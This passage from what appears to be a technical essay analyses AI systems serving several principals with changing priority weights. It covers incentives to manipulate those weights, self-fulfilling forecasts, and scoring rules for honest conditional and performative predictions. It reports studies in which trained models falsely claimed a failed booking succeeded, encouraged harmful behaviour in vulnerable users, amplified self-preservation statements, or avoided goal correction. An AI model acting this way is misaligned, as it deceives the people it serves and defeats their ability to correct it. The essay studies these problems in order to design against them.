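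Carroll and colleagues suggest that the same model could describe how a group's combined preferences change, and a shift in priority weights is one such change. If the AI in the worked example received the weighted sum every day, taking action *a* once would gain it 0.57 a day, enough to make up a one-off loss of 3 within six days. Making the AI plan only one step ahead would help with slow schemes like this, but Carroll and colleagues show that some influence brings an immediate gain, as clickbait does for a website.

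### Influence that emerges in training

Experiments suggest that training can produce such strategies in language models without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. The model learned to tell users it had booked their tickets when its booking tool had failed. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to identify them from their background and treated the others normally.

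Adding ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using other models to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment used language models to simulate users, so it can't show how often real people would reward this behaviour. It shows that a system can learn to influence the people who score it when it gains from doing so.

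A newer experiment is closer to the problem with weights, because the model's own behaviour shapes the goal it later pursues. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, first trained a model so that its good answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor ones did not. A judge then compared the model's answers for quality. A reward model trained on these comparisons learned to reward the word itself, and further training against that reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Human judges in a survey also preferred the answers with the word, and the researchers amplified brand promotion and statements about self-preservation as well. When they made both kinds of answer similar in quality, the effect disappeared. Existing remedies either failed to solve the problem or made the answers worse.

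The comparisons recorded which answer was better but not why. Similarly, the weight update records which principal was right but not whether the AI arranged the result. However, Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and the word into the model, and their explanation doesn't require the model to have planned anything. Neither experiment involved several principals or priority weights. The experiments make it plausible that an AI trained on a later weighted sum would learn to move the weights, but they can't show how large the effect would be.

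### Making the AI plan with the mixture

In theory, the simplest remedy is to use Critch and Russell's formula as written. The AI must then ignore its own knowledge whenever it plans. Suppose opening a valve is worth 1 to each principal if the valve works and −2 if it fails. One principal is 90% sure that it will work and the other 50%, so with equal weights the mixture forecast is 70%. The AI calculates an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 for each principal and opens the valve, even if it knows that the valve will fail.

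It is also unclear how to train such an AI. A system that learns by trial and error learns the actual effects of its actions, so if its reward is the later weighted sum, it will tend to become the kind of AI that gains from shifting the weights. To plan with the mixture, it would have to practise in simulations based on each principal's beliefs.

The AI could share what it knows about the valve before the principals agree on a policy. If they believe it, they no longer disagree, so the AI can't shift the weights by opening the valve. But the AI will keep learning after it starts work. If principals can revise their forecasts later, an AI that plans with its own beliefs can shift the weights by choosing whom to inform and when.

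### Freezing the weights

Permanently fixing the weights removes the AI's motive to change them and the principals' motives to exaggerate or steer outcomes to gain weight. But it also rules out bets like the one on the cake.

A less drastic option is to let the weights change but make the AI judge every plan by the weights it has now. This can backfire if the AI foresees its own later choices. Splitting the cake scores 20 by the robot's current equal weights, and giving it all to one person scores 15. The robot knows that looking at the cake will change its weights and lead it to give one person the whole cake, so it would sacrifice up to 5 units to avoid looking.

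Everitt and colleagues show the same problem in a grid where an agent starts with the wrong goal, collecting rocks. Passing a user would correct its goal to collecting diamonds. An agent that foresees the correction and judges the future by its current goal avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. They solve this by making the agent plan as if its goal will never change. It then has no reason to avoid the user and collects diamonds as intended.

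A robot built like this would be indifferent to whether it looks at the cake. But it would sometimes plan badly, because it would mispredict its own behaviour. For example, it might set out two plates and then give the whole cake to Alice. The solution also requires that the agent's goal have no direct effect on the world. Priority weights may well have such an effect, because a principal who sees their weight collapse may leave the agreement. If the AI needs that principal's money or computers, it again has a reason to manage the weights.

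### Ignoring effects that pass through the weights

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes that an agent should plan as if its actions had no effect on certain sensitive parts of the world. In the paper's example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the shorter path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10, because the long way gets only 1. The proposed agent plans as if nothing it does will move the person, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

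For priority weights, this means the AI judges each action by the weights that would have resulted from a default action, such as doing nothing. The AI still uses the real weights once they have changed, so bets between principals still take effect. The table compares what different kinds of AI would gain, by their own scoring, from taking action a at no cost and from looking at the cake.

| How the AI plans | Gain from doing a | Gain from looking at the cake |
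|---|---|---|
| Mixture forecast, updated weights | 0 | 7 |
| Own beliefs, updated weights | 0.57 | 7 |
| Own beliefs, current weights, foresees later changes | 0 | −5 |
| Own beliefs, current weights, ignores later changes | 0 | 0 |
| Own beliefs, ignores its effects on the weights | 0 | 0 |

The last two kinds of AI have no motive to move the weights, but they won't make any effort to settle a bet either. If looking at the cake has any downside, the robot won't look, so Alice and Bob would have to make looking one of its fixed duties.

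Removing the motive doesn't prevent side effects. If a is useful for some other reason, the AI will do it anyway, and principal 1's weight will rise to 0.643. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. In a simulation of a system that recommends articles, their method slowed the drift in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. But tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Priority weights may be just as easy to move by accident, since a principal who predicts the effects of the AI's routine work slightly better will keep gaining weight.

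The AI also has to work out what the weights would have been if it had acted differently. Experiments generally can't reveal this when the effects extend over several steps, so the AI needs a good simulation. Armstrong and colleagues propose a related method, in which an agent pursues the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy. A shared AI could use the weights that would have followed if it had only read an agreed list of instruments. But the longer it acts, the less the real world resembles the one where it only read instruments. If its work led to a crisis that one principal had predicted, that principal would get no credit, because the crisis wouldn't have happened in the simulated world.

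### Limits and vetoes

A designer who can't remove the motive could limit its effects. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift a person's preferences from where they would be under a baseline policy, both in one step and in total. A similar cap could apply to weights. If the AI could move principal 1's weight at most 0.05 from the baseline, its gain in the worked example would fall from 0.57 to 0.20. The AI would still have a reason to move the weight by the full 0.05, and the designer would again need to know what the weights would have been under the baseline.

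Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewarded some unwanted influence or was too cautious. One of the cautious ones allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have. A shared AI with changing weights would then have to leave no principal worse off than if it had done nothing. This would stop the AI from taking action a, which leaves each principal 0.5 worse off.

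Whether this rule allows the cake bet depends on whose beliefs the robot uses to apply it. Suppose Alice and Bob would share the cake equally if the robot did nothing. Each expects to gain from the bet, so a robot that used their beliefs could go ahead. But no single estimate of the chance of red makes the bet better than an equal split for both of them, so a robot that used its own beliefs would have to refuse.

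## Forecasts that the AI's own actions make true

An AI with no motive to shift the weights can still shift them by accident. The weights affect the AI's actions, those actions affect what happens, and what happens changes the weights. Through this loop, a principal who understands the world no better than anyone else can end up with nearly all the weight, even if nobody lies or tampers with anything.

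### A loop at the reservoir

Suppose Lowland and Highland share an AI that manages a reservoir. Lowland wants the water low, to leave room for floods, and Highland wants it high. Each Monday the AI picks one region at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. If it picks Lowland, it drains the reservoir, and the water is low by Sunday. Otherwise the water stays high. Every week Lowland forecasts an 80% chance of low water on Sunday and Highland forecasts 30%, and the AI applies the Bayesian weight update to Sunday's reading.

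Low water multiplies Lowland's odds (its weight divided by Highland's) by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. High water divides them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If Lowland's weight is w, the water is low with probability w, so the two effects balance when

w × ln 2.67 = (1 − w) × ln 3.5

which gives w = 0.56.

| Lowland's weight | Chance of low water | Typical weekly change in Lowland's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | × 0.56 |
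| 0.5 | 50% | × 0.87 |
| 0.56 | 56% | × 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 70% | × 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 90% | × 2.13 |

Lowland's weight tends to drift towards one when it is above 0.56 and towards zero when it is below, though chance can move it past 0.56 in either direction. When the two regions start with equal weights, Lowland ends up with almost all the weight in about 43% of runs, and Highland does in the rest. After only five weeks, one region has more than 95% of the weight in nearly four runs out of five.

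Whichever region wins, its forecast turns out to have been more accurate. If Lowland has taken over, the water has been low almost every week, so Lowland's 80% was a better forecast than Highland's 30%. If Highland has taken over, the water has been high, and Highland's 30% was better. Someone who checked only the accuracy of the forecasts would approve of either result, although neither region knew more than the other about rain or valves.

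A proper score doesn't prevent this. Under the score-based weight update with a quadratic score, the tipping point is 0.55, halfway between the two forecasts. Smaller steps make the process slower but more predictable. With very small steps and equal starting weights, Highland nearly always wins, because 0.5 is below the tipping point.

### Leaving the AI's choices out of the update

The loop doesn't arise if the AI follows Critch and Russell's formula exactly. To get a principal's probability for the AI's whole record, you multiply the probability of each action by the probability of each observation once the AI had acted. The formula uses only the probabilities of the observations. Both regions know that draining the reservoir lowers the water, so once the AI has drained it, each gives low water a probability of 1 and the weights don't change. The 80% and the 30% were really forecasts of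 which region the AI would serve, and regions gain no weight for those under the formula. If the regions disagreed about whether the valve worked, the weights would still change, as they should.

Under Critch and Russell's assumptions, including the action terms would do no harm. They assume that all the principals know the AI's policy, so everyone would give each action the same probability, and this common factor would cancel when the weights are rescaled. Real principals are unlikely to know a powerful AI's policy that well. An engineer might ask each principal for a model that predicts the AI's log, then multiply that principal's weight by the probability the model gives to everything in the log. That would bring back the action terms, and therefore the loop.

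*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same mistake in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it assigns a 100% chance to the prize being in the chosen box, when the true chance is still 50%. The remedy is to drop the term for how likely the action was under each hypothesis and to learn only from what the action led to.

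The proof of the theorem imagines a coin that decides whose model of the world is right, and this coin corresponds to the hidden prize. An AI that draws Lowland's name, drains the reservoir and then counts the draining in Lowland's favour is mistaking its own draw for evidence about the coin. If Lowland had been certain that the AI would drain the reservoir and Highland certain that it would not, the first draw would have fixed the weights permanently.

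The correction requires the AI to know what causes what. As Ortega and colleagues point out, if somebody put the prize into whichever box the model chose, the choice would be good evidence of where the prize is. A shared AI therefore has to know which entries in its log it caused. Suppose an engineer sometimes opens the valve by hand. A principal deserves weight for predicting the engineer's behaviour, which is part of the world, but not for predicting the AI's. The AI can't tell these cases apart if its log records only "valve opened".

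### Actions that the AI never takes

To use the formula, the AI needs *conditional forecasts*, meaning what each principal expects to observe if the AI takes a given action. But the AI takes only one action at a time, so most of these forecasts are never tested.

In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that a forecaster can gain by lying when its forecasts guide a decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells their example. A decision maker chooses whichever of two projects the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. The forecaster believes that project A has a 50% chance of success and project B a 25% chance. If it reports this honestly, the decision maker chooses A, and the forecaster expects a quadratic score of 0.75. If it instead says that A has a 20% chance and reports honestly on B, the decision maker chooses B, and the forecaster expects a score of 0.81,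 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The lie about A doesn't lower the forecaster's score, because nobody finds out whether A would have succeeded.

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem is general. If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no score that treats all outcomes alike apart from their probabilities can guarantee both that the forecaster describes the best action honestly and that the decision maker takes it. Giving the forecaster shares in the project, as described earlier, avoids this only because shares treat success and failure differently.

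Markets have the same weakness. The economist Robin Hanson proposed running a separate prediction market for each action and cancelling the bets on actions that the decision maker doesn't take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing, because the solar bets are cancelled and the trader didn't change the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, which the trader thinks is worse, and the trader expects to earn 2/9. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still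 describes using such markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

A principal who wants influence over the AI has even more reason to lie about actions the AI won't take. Suppose the regions start with equal weights and the AI can build either a canal or a levee. Highland values the canal at 10 and the levee at 5. Lowland values protection from floods at 8, is sure that the levee would provide it, and gives the canal a 50% chance of doing so. If Lowland is honest, the canal scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and the levee scores 6.5, so the AI builds the canal. If Lowland says that the canal would certainly fail, the canal's score drops to 5 and the AI builds the levee. Lowland then expects 8 instead of 4, and it loses no weight for the lie because the AI never builds the canal, so the forecast is never tested.

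### Choosing at random to keep forecasters honest

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market gives every trader a strict reason to be honest about every action only if each action has some chance of happening. If the decision maker will never take a particular action, two traders who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any report. The same report is then best for both, though at most one of them can honestly make it.

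Their remedy is to choose the action at random, giving every action at least a small probability, and to divide the score by the probability of the action taken. The score for an action taken with probability 0.01 is therefore multiplied by 100. On average, this multiplier cancels out the probability, so each forecaster expects the same total as if every action were taken and scored normally. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant picks the question at random and weights the mark accordingly, students have no reason to neglect any question.

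The drawback is that the decision maker must occasionally take the worst action, with a probability that can be as small as it likes but not zero. This may be acceptable for a company choosing between solar and wind, but two governments are unlikely to sign an agreement under which their AI starts a war one time in a thousand so that its advisers report their beliefs honestly.

Priority weights add another problem, because the score-based update needs scores between 0 and 1. If some action has a probability of 1%, the AI must shrink all the scores a hundredfold before dividing by the probabilities. This shrinks the bets on the action it takes 99% of the time to about a hundredth of their size.

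The proof also assumes that forecasters don't care which action the decision maker takes, but principals care a great deal. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of building whichever of the canal and the levee scores higher, and a 1% chance of building the other. Lowland's lie about the canal is now occasionally tested, and Lowland loses about 0.0006 of the total weight on average. But the lie also raises the chance of the levee from 1% to 99%, which is worth almost 4 to Lowland. Randomising therefore hardly restrains principals, though it works for paid experts with no interest in the decision.

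### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson avoids Othman and Sandholm's result without random choices by using two or more forecasters, who each give a conditional forecast for every action. The decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the best one. Each forecaster's reward is their own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero.

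In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose one forecaster falsely says that A has a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%. The decision maker relies on the 50% forecast and chooses A, and the liar expects to lose 0.09 to the honest forecaster. If both say 20%, the decision maker chooses B and neither forecaster gains anything, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A.

Hudson's theorem generalises this. The forecasters are in equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing only their own report, and in any equilibrium of this contest everyone expects a payment of exactly zero. If somebody overstated the value of the chosen action, a rival could report it honestly without changing the choice. If somebody understated the value of the best action, a rival could report it honestly and get it chosen. Either rival would expect a positive payment, so neither misreport can occur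 in equilibrium. The decision maker therefore takes the best action and gets an honest forecast of it. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other actions, though they may lose nothing either. Hudson also proved that among rules that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters symmetrically, only zero-sum ones can lead to the best action and an honest forecast of it in every equilibrium.

A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for more actions can randomise among them. Unlike in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, the random choice can leave out any action the decision maker would refuse to take if they knew the truth, so they don't have to risk a catastrophe.

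Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks learn how their forecasts would affect the choice of action. Networks trained on an ordinary score learned to manipulate that choice. Their forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but their accuracy over all the actions soon fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. When the competing forecasts differed slightly, it did so faster than training in which manipulation went unrewarded. These results support the theory in a setting built to match it, but they don't show what would happen with larger models or real decisions.

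The design suits priority weights better than the other remedies do, because the score-based update is already zero-sum. But the theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, while the weight update exists because principals disagree. Suppose both regions want to prevent a flood, and the AI can install a pump or a barrier.

| | Lowland's chance of success | Highland's chance of success | Lowland's expected gain in weight |
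|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 60% | 50% | 0.0025 |
| Barrier | 55% | 15% | 0.04 |

If both regions report honestly, the AI installs the pump, because 60% is the most favourable forecast. If Lowland instead gives the pump only a 40% chance, the most favourable forecast for the pump is Highland's 50%, and the AI builds the barrier. Lowland thinks this is the worse choice, but it expects to gain 16 times as much weight because the regions disagree so much more about the barrier. Its false forecast for the pump is never tested, because the AI doesn't install the pump. So joint scoring removes the incentive to steer the AI towards predictable actions, but principals still have an incentive to steer it towards actions they disagree about. Joint scoring also doesn't address Lowland's direct interest in which project the AI builds.

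### Forecasts that change events by being made

Sometimes a forecast affects the event directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on predictions that change the events they predict, which can make the predictions wrong or self-fulfilling. For example, if a government that shares an AI announces that a currency will probably collapse, people may sell the currency, which could help cause the collapse.

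In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen *after* making it. The same event may have several honest forecasts. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If readers respond as the paper assumes, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability of a run once published.

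Suppose the newspaper uses a quadratic score. An honest forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected score of 0.91. But if the AI says that a run is certain, the resulting panic makes a run 94.6% likely, and the expected score is 0.946. The AI's best forecast is therefore slightly dishonest and ruins the bank. Proper scores reward accuracy, and accuracy is easier when events are predictable, so a forecaster with influence has a reason to push events towards certainty.

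Chan's *drift model* shows how the size of the misreport depends on the forecaster's influence. Let P be the probability of the event without any influence, and suppose the forecast moves it a fraction α of the way towards the report R. With a quadratic score and α below one half, the best report is

R = P + α(2P − 1) / (2 − 4α)

or the nearest possible probability if this is below 0 or above 1.

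| Probability without influence | Influence α | Best report | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 61% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 68% | 62% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 84% | 80% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 100% | 86% |

A principal competing for weight would lie differently. Under the score-based update, what matters is the difference between its own score and its rival's. If the rival forecasts Q, the best report becomes

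R = P + α(P − Q) / (1 − 2α)

When the rival's forecast is also P, the principal does best to report honestly, as in Hudson's contest. Otherwise, the principal exaggerates the disagreement. With P at 60% and α at 0.3, it reports about 68% if the rival says 50% and about 45% if the rival says 80%. A forecaster with no rival behaves like one whose rival always says 50%.

### How close to honest a score can get

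Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper score, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some other report has a higher expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the report with the highest expected score is almost never exactly honest, except possibly when it gives a probability of 0 or 1.

If an event has two possible outcomes and there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects it, a designer can bring the forecaster's report as close to honest as desired. The score has to penalize misreports heavily compared with what the forecaster gains by moving the event. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential function to do this at every probability, but it makes the penalties very uneven. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast can move the event's probability by up to half a point, and the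 designer wants the report to be within one point of the truth. A small error near 67% would then be penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that some unevenness is unavoidable, and it grows exponentially as the designer demands more accuracy.

With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Every proper score leaves some error, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the error is at least proportional to that influence. In a simulation with five outcomes and a quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random ways for the probabilities to respond and completed the calculation for 948 of them. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. They conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in this simplified setting,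 even with a score that would make forecasters without influence report honestly.

The uneven penalties are a particular problem for priority weights. No event can change a score by more than 1, so for most probabilities, an error would carry almost no penalty. Principals who disagreed at those probabilities would also make practically no bets.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead training an AI forecaster to match what happened, treating the outcome as unaffected by its forecast, then repeating the process with the new forecast. Under suitable conditions, this process settles on an honest forecast, and the forecaster doesn't choose among honest forecasts for its own benefit. They also found that a prediction market's forecasts are close to honest if each trader has only a small share of the market. An engineer could train the AI's own forecasting system this way, but couldn't train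 a government to ignore its influence on the outcome. An AI with three or four principals is also very different from a market of small traders.

### Flat pay with audits

The audits in Chan's model are more likely to catch larger misreports. If the forecaster also receives a strictly proper score, a larger fine shrinks the misreport but never eliminates it, unless the event's undisturbed probability, P, is 0%, 50% or 100%. With P at 60% and α at 0.3, the forecaster's best report falls from about 68% without audits to 62% with a moderate fine and 61% with a heavy one.

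Honesty becomes optimal if the forecaster receives a flat salary and risks a fine for misreporting, because the forecast then affects only the expected fine, which is lowest when the forecast is truthful. This might suit a paid expert, but for principals the equivalent of a flat salary is a weight that changes only when somebody fails an audit, which rules out bets like the one on the cake. Chan also acknowledges that the audits assume some knowledge of the true probability, and an auditor who knew that much about a war or an epidemic would have little need to ask the principals.

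### Forecasting what follows each response

Sometimes no forecast can come true. If officials respond to a forecast of many Covid cases by ordering social distancing, there will be few cases, and if they respond to a forecast of few cases by doing nothing, there will be many. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, solve this by asking for two forecasts, one for what happens with social distancing and one for what happens without it. Both can be correct if the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision. They also prove that, when we know only which variables affect which, we can be sure a correct forecast exists only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome in any other way.

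This is a reason for a shared AI to keep its principals' forecasts private. If only the AI sees the forecasts, they can affect events only through its actions, so conditioning on those actions is enough. If the public sees them too, each principal must also forecast what will follow every possible public reaction.

However, even when a correct forecast exists, it may not be the most rewarding one. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scores still fail in general when a forecast can influence which condition occurs. One of their two remedies rewards the forecaster according to how well things go for the decision maker, and adds a proper score too small to make a worse action more rewarding than a better one. This requires a known minimum gap between the values of any two actions. It also requires a single measure of how well things went, which principals with different goals don't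 have.

The other remedy removes the reward for making events predictable. An expected quadratic score falls short of 1 partly because of the forecaster's squared error and partly because the event is unpredictable. An influential forecaster can reduce the second part by pushing the event towards certainty. If the same situation occurs at least twice, the decision maker can estimate the squared error alone. For example, if a forecaster says 70% and the event happens on 6 out of 10 occasions, the estimate is (0.7 − 0.6)² − (0.6 × 0.4)/9, or about −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the estimates are right on average, and the forecaster's incentives depend only on the average.

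The score-based weight update already does this in part. Unpredictability lowers every principal's score by the same amount, so it cancels when the AI compares them. But the comparison also rewards a principal for moving the event away from what the rivals predicted, which is why influential principals exaggerate their disagreements. Scoring each principal only on their own estimated error would remove that incentive, but the results wouldn't sum to a fixed total, and rescaling them would make each one depend on the rivals' errors again. The method also needs repeated events, so it might work for weekly water levels but not for the collapse of a treaty.

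### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to avoid rewarding an *oracle* for influencing people. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, but it might word its answers to manipulate whoever reads them. In their design, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everybody, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened, using a proper scoring rule. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. Its best answer is therefore what it expects to happen if nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as a diagram in which nothing leads from the world where people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

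Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict the fixed profits almost perfectly, but its published predictions stayed wrong. If a company's fixed profit was 6, the network predicted 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

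This is a serious drawback for an investor but sometimes an advantage for a government. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acted on them. Lowland needs a forecast of the flood that would happen without a warning.

To apply the method to priority weights, the AI would update them only after events for which it had ignored the forecasts. It would have to ignore every principal's forecast of the same event, because Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer would let the second answer influence the outcome. If the AI did this for 1% of events, it would learn about its principals a hundredth as often, and it would sometimes have to respond to a flood or a war without using their forecasts. The weights would still affect its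 actions during those events, so it would also need to condition on its actions, or the loop at the reservoir would continue.

The incentives carry over even less well. An oracle of this design has no goal except its score, while a principal cares what the AI does with the other 99% of forecasts. In the earlier product launch example, the division head's lie lowered their expected score by 0.01 and gained them 0.1 from the funding. If only 1% of forecasts counted, the expected loss would fall to 0.0001, while the gain would stay at about 0.1.

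The method is more promising for forecasts that the AI makes itself, because a designer can choose what the AI's forecasting system is rewarded for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which people read every answer, but the system plans using a model of the world where some answers go unread. People therefore don't have to ignore useful forecasts, but the answers are only as good as the system's model of a world that nobody ever observes.
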